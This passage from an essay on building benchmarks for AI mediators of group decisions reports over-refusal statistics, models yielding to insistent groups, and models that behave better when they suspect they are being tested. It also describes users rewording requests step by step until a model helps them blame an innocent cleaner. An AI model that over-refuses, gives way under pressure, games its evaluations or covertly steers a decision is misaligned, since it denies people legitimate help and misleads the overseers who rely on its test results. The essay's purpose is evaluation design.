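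That trade-off is a good reason to report false overrides and missed wrongs separately. But PrincipalBench rewards loyalty to one client, and a mediator has several clients who disagree. An assistant with that kind of loyalty would also be the wrong mediator if all the clients wanted to blame the cleaner.

Most tests of excessive refusal use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested harder requests, in which a user wants help breaking a rule that doesn't deserve to be obeyed. Some of the rules came from bodies with no authority to impose them, and others were unjust, unfairly applied, or subject to justified exceptions. The 18 model versions tested, from seven families, refused 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason not to obey the rule, but often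 still declined to help.

This failure could hurt a dissenter. Suppose company policy caps room rates just below the price of the hotel, and all five colleagues want to book it anyway so that nobody is left out. An AI that refuses, perhaps on ethical grounds, would enforce the exclusion they are trying to avoid. Pattison and colleagues included rules that were just as controls, and a test of mediators should do the same. But each of their users writes alone, and they kept only cases in which a reasonable observer would see the injustice immediately, which would probably have ruled out the distant accessible hotel.

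*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) puts a model under pressure in a team of two to five, where a scripted teammate causes trouble, for instance by pushing for an unsafe shortcut. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests of resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct. Unsafe approvals increased when more teammates pushed together. The models also passed only 14% of the tests of handling conflict, and in 81% of runs they accepted a weaker offer from an insistent teammate. These results suggest that a model may refuse one person's dangerous request and still yield to a group, but the teammates were software and the tasks had answers that code could check.

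Blatantly unethical requests seem fairly easy for most recent models to recognise. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude models challenged instructions to lie and fabricate a report, and proposed an ethical plan instead. A DeepSeek model accepted the instructions and recommended firing an entire night shift. Most assistants would also challenge the five who want to blame the cleaner if they stated their aim as openly.

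OpenAI's own test is broader and measures whether models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses. Another model grades each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures date from March 2026, before the October revision of the Spec.

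Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the totals too seriously, because nobody weighted the prompts by importance. A model that handled every clause about tone correctly and failed every one about harm to outsiders might get a respectable score. The conversations are also simple and free of tricks, and they distinguish users from developers but not from each other. A high score therefore doesn't show what the model would do when four users outvote one.

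### A test built from pairs

A better test would start with a story about a group and change one detail at a time. Some changes should alter the AI's response and others shouldn't.

| What changes | First version | Second version | Expected effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of majority | The lodge wins 3 to 2 | The lodge wins 4 to 1 | None |
| Severity | One colleague gets the smallest bedroom | One colleague can't enter the building | Silence becomes a flag |
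| Who is harmed | An avalanche would hit only the climbers, who accept the risk | It could also hit a busy path below | Silence becomes a flag or a refusal |
| Who dissents | The newest member objects | The manager raises the same objection | None |
| Insistence | The group asks once | The group asks five times and adds no new facts | None |

The first row works only if the prompt makes clear that people voted on where they would like to stay, not on what is fair. The prompt should also state the aggregation rule, since models otherwise choose different ones.

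Each story needs six versions, the original and one for each of the five changes. Testing every combination of changes would take 32 versions per story. With 100 stories, that is 3,200 conversations instead of 600. The shorter test would miss some problems that appear only when changes are combined, such as a model that yields to insistence only from a manager, so the designers should add the combinations they most expect to cause trouble.

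Wu and colleagues' benchmark can help show why a model fails, because it runs each task with the model alone, then in a team where everyone behaves well, and then with the troublesome teammate. A mediator could likewise be tested on the bare facts, then with a group that has an acceptable plan, and then with a group that has a bad one. If it recognises the exclusion when working alone but still books the lodge for the four, it needs training in speaking up rather than in noticing the exclusion.

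Using simulated group members also requires care, because a mediator that detects it is talking to software may behave differently with a human team. *Beyond Sycophancy* compared pressure from users with pressure from other AIs, and seven of the eight models it tested responded measurably differently to the two.

### Scoring the results

Suppose two models each face 100 acceptable choices and 100 seriously wrong ones. The counts below are invented, and the last two rows use the values from the threshold calculation.

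| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable: stayed silent | 98 | 70 |
| Acceptable: flagged | 2 | 20 |
| Acceptable: refused (false overrides) | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong: stayed silent (missed wrongs) | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong: flagged | 40 | 25 |
| Wrong: refused | 30 | 70 |
| Value per 1,000 choices if half are wrong | +1,990 | +2,600 |
| Value per 1,000 choices if 2% are wrong | +60 | −1,240 |

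Model B scores best on the test set but does far more harm than good in ordinary use, where its false overrides greatly outnumber the wrongs it stops. Researchers who publish a score should therefore state how common they assume serious wrongs to be.

Even with its clean record, Model A may sometimes override acceptable choices. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 100 trials that is 3%, and a 3% rate of false overrides would turn Model A's +60 into roughly −290. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 acceptable choices, none of which the model overrides. Most of the test should therefore consist of ordinary, harmless plans, which are easy to write.

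The test should score the AI's choice of response separately. If the four colleagues don't know about the steps, an AI that refuses has caught the problem, but its response is stronger than necessary. Reviewers could mark the mildest response that would deal with each problem, and the test could count how often the AI does more or less than that. Covertly reshaping the decision should always count as a failure, even when the hotel is the fairer choice. Ordinary code can catch some of this by comparing the totals the AI reports with the ratings members gave.

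Calibration measures whether the AI's confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives each of ten plans a 90% chance of being seriously wrong, independent people should judge about nine of them seriously wrong. Suppose they judge only six that way. With a refusal threshold of 73%, the AI would refuse all ten. Refusing is worth 8 for a seriously wrong plan and −12 for an acceptable one, so the total value would be 6 × 8 − 4 × 12 = 0, no better than not intervening. If the AI had correctly estimated 60%, it would have flagged all ten instead. Flagging is worth 4 for a seriously wrong plan and −1 for an acceptable one, so the total would have been 6 × 4 − 4 × 1 = 20.

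A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that the plan is wrong and y is 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better. Unlike calibration alone, the score also depends on how well the model tells wrong plans from sound ones. If 2% of plans are wrong, a model that answers "2%" every time is perfectly calibrated but useless. Its Brier score is 0.0196, and a model that can tell the plans apart should score lower.

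### When the raters disagree

These scores all require somebody to decide which choices are wrong. Letting a majority of raters decide brings back the original problem, because a panel of 100 people may include only one or two wheelchair users, and their judgement about the lodge would barely affect the result.

When raters disagree, designers can use the split as the label. If 60% of raters think that booking the lodge is unfair when the accessible hotel is two hours away, the label is 0.6, and the AI gets its best expected Brier score by estimating 60%. Silence or a flag should not count as a serious error in such a case, but a refusal should lose points because it treats an open question as settled. Asking raters what they assumed also helps, since some may have thought the colleague could join by video. Part of the disagreement may disappear once everyone has the same facts.

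AI graders are cheap, but they are least dependable on borderline cases. In Li and Shi's study, three AI judges agreed perfectly about whether clear cases involved a failure. But on one small model's outputs, which were often borderline, two judges agreed barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People should grade the borderline cases, because that is where a mediator's thresholds matter most.

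Raters should come from the places where people use the assistant, and translating the scenarios isn't enough. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* matched its English and Japanese instructions for content and length, which is useful for studying the effect of language, but a translated story about a British work trip still reflects British customs. People in each place could write their own stories about teasing, seniority or who pays for dinner. Where raters in two countries disagree, the test can reward the AI for asking the group about its customs. In both countries, the test should still require the AI to refuse to frame a cleaner.

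### Long chats and careful wording

A short test can miss a model that gives way slowly. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. Even an AI with only a 5% chance of giving in each time the five repeat their request has about a 40% chance of giving in within ten attempts, if each attempt is independent.

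A test should therefore run for many rounds and record when the AI changes its position and what preceded the change. If the fifth colleague has said they would rather stay home, the AI should drop its objection. If the other four have only become annoyed, it shouldn't withdraw its warning about the steps, but it also shouldn't repeat it whenever the breakfast comes up. The test could deduct points for each repetition that adds nothing.

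Groups will also learn to word their requests to avoid a refusal. After one refusal, the five could open a new chat, leave out their confession and ask for a message saying that the cleaner was the last person in the room, which might be true. Then they could ask the AI to make it "a bit firmer". The finished message would blame her even though neither request contained the lie.

To test this, a human tester could rewrite a refused request until the AI complies, while researchers count the attempts. Each of these conversations needs an innocent version in which the group honestly believes the cleaner damaged the room and wants to report it fairly. Otherwise, developers might train the model to refuse every complaint about a cleaner. If the five have removed all evidence of what they did, the AI shouldn't be marked down for missing the plot, since a careful human assistant would have missed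 it too.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better because it thinks somebody is watching. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations because it recognised when it was being tested. Checking a model's written reasoning for such suspicions isn't enough. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to describe a model's internal activity in words, and found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

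Tests of group ethics are particularly easy for an AI to recognize, because real colleagues rarely introduce themselves, vote 4 to 1 for a lodge with steps and mention a wheelchair, all within six messages. Designers can make the test less obvious by placing the decision in a long thread about invoices and train times, with some jokes and a few people who never answer. They can also run a realistic and an obviously artificial version of the same story. If the AI flags the steps in the artificial version but books the lodge without mentioning them in the realistic one, its test score overstates how well it will protect people.

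Suspicion could also cause the opposite error, because a model that has learned that stories about groups usually contain an ethical trap may look for one in every holiday plan. This is another reason to include thousands of ordinary plans, including some that mention wheelchairs, avalanches or cleaners but have nothing wrong with them.

Even a thorough test may miss serious problems. After Claude models were involved in real cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. A developer should keep checking a mediator after deployment, with the groups' permission, and compare how often it flags plans or refuses with the rates seen in testing. If it flagged 2% of harmless plans in the laboratory but flags 15% in offices, the laboratory groups were too unlike the real ones, and the developer needs new test scenarios before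 adjusting the thresholds.
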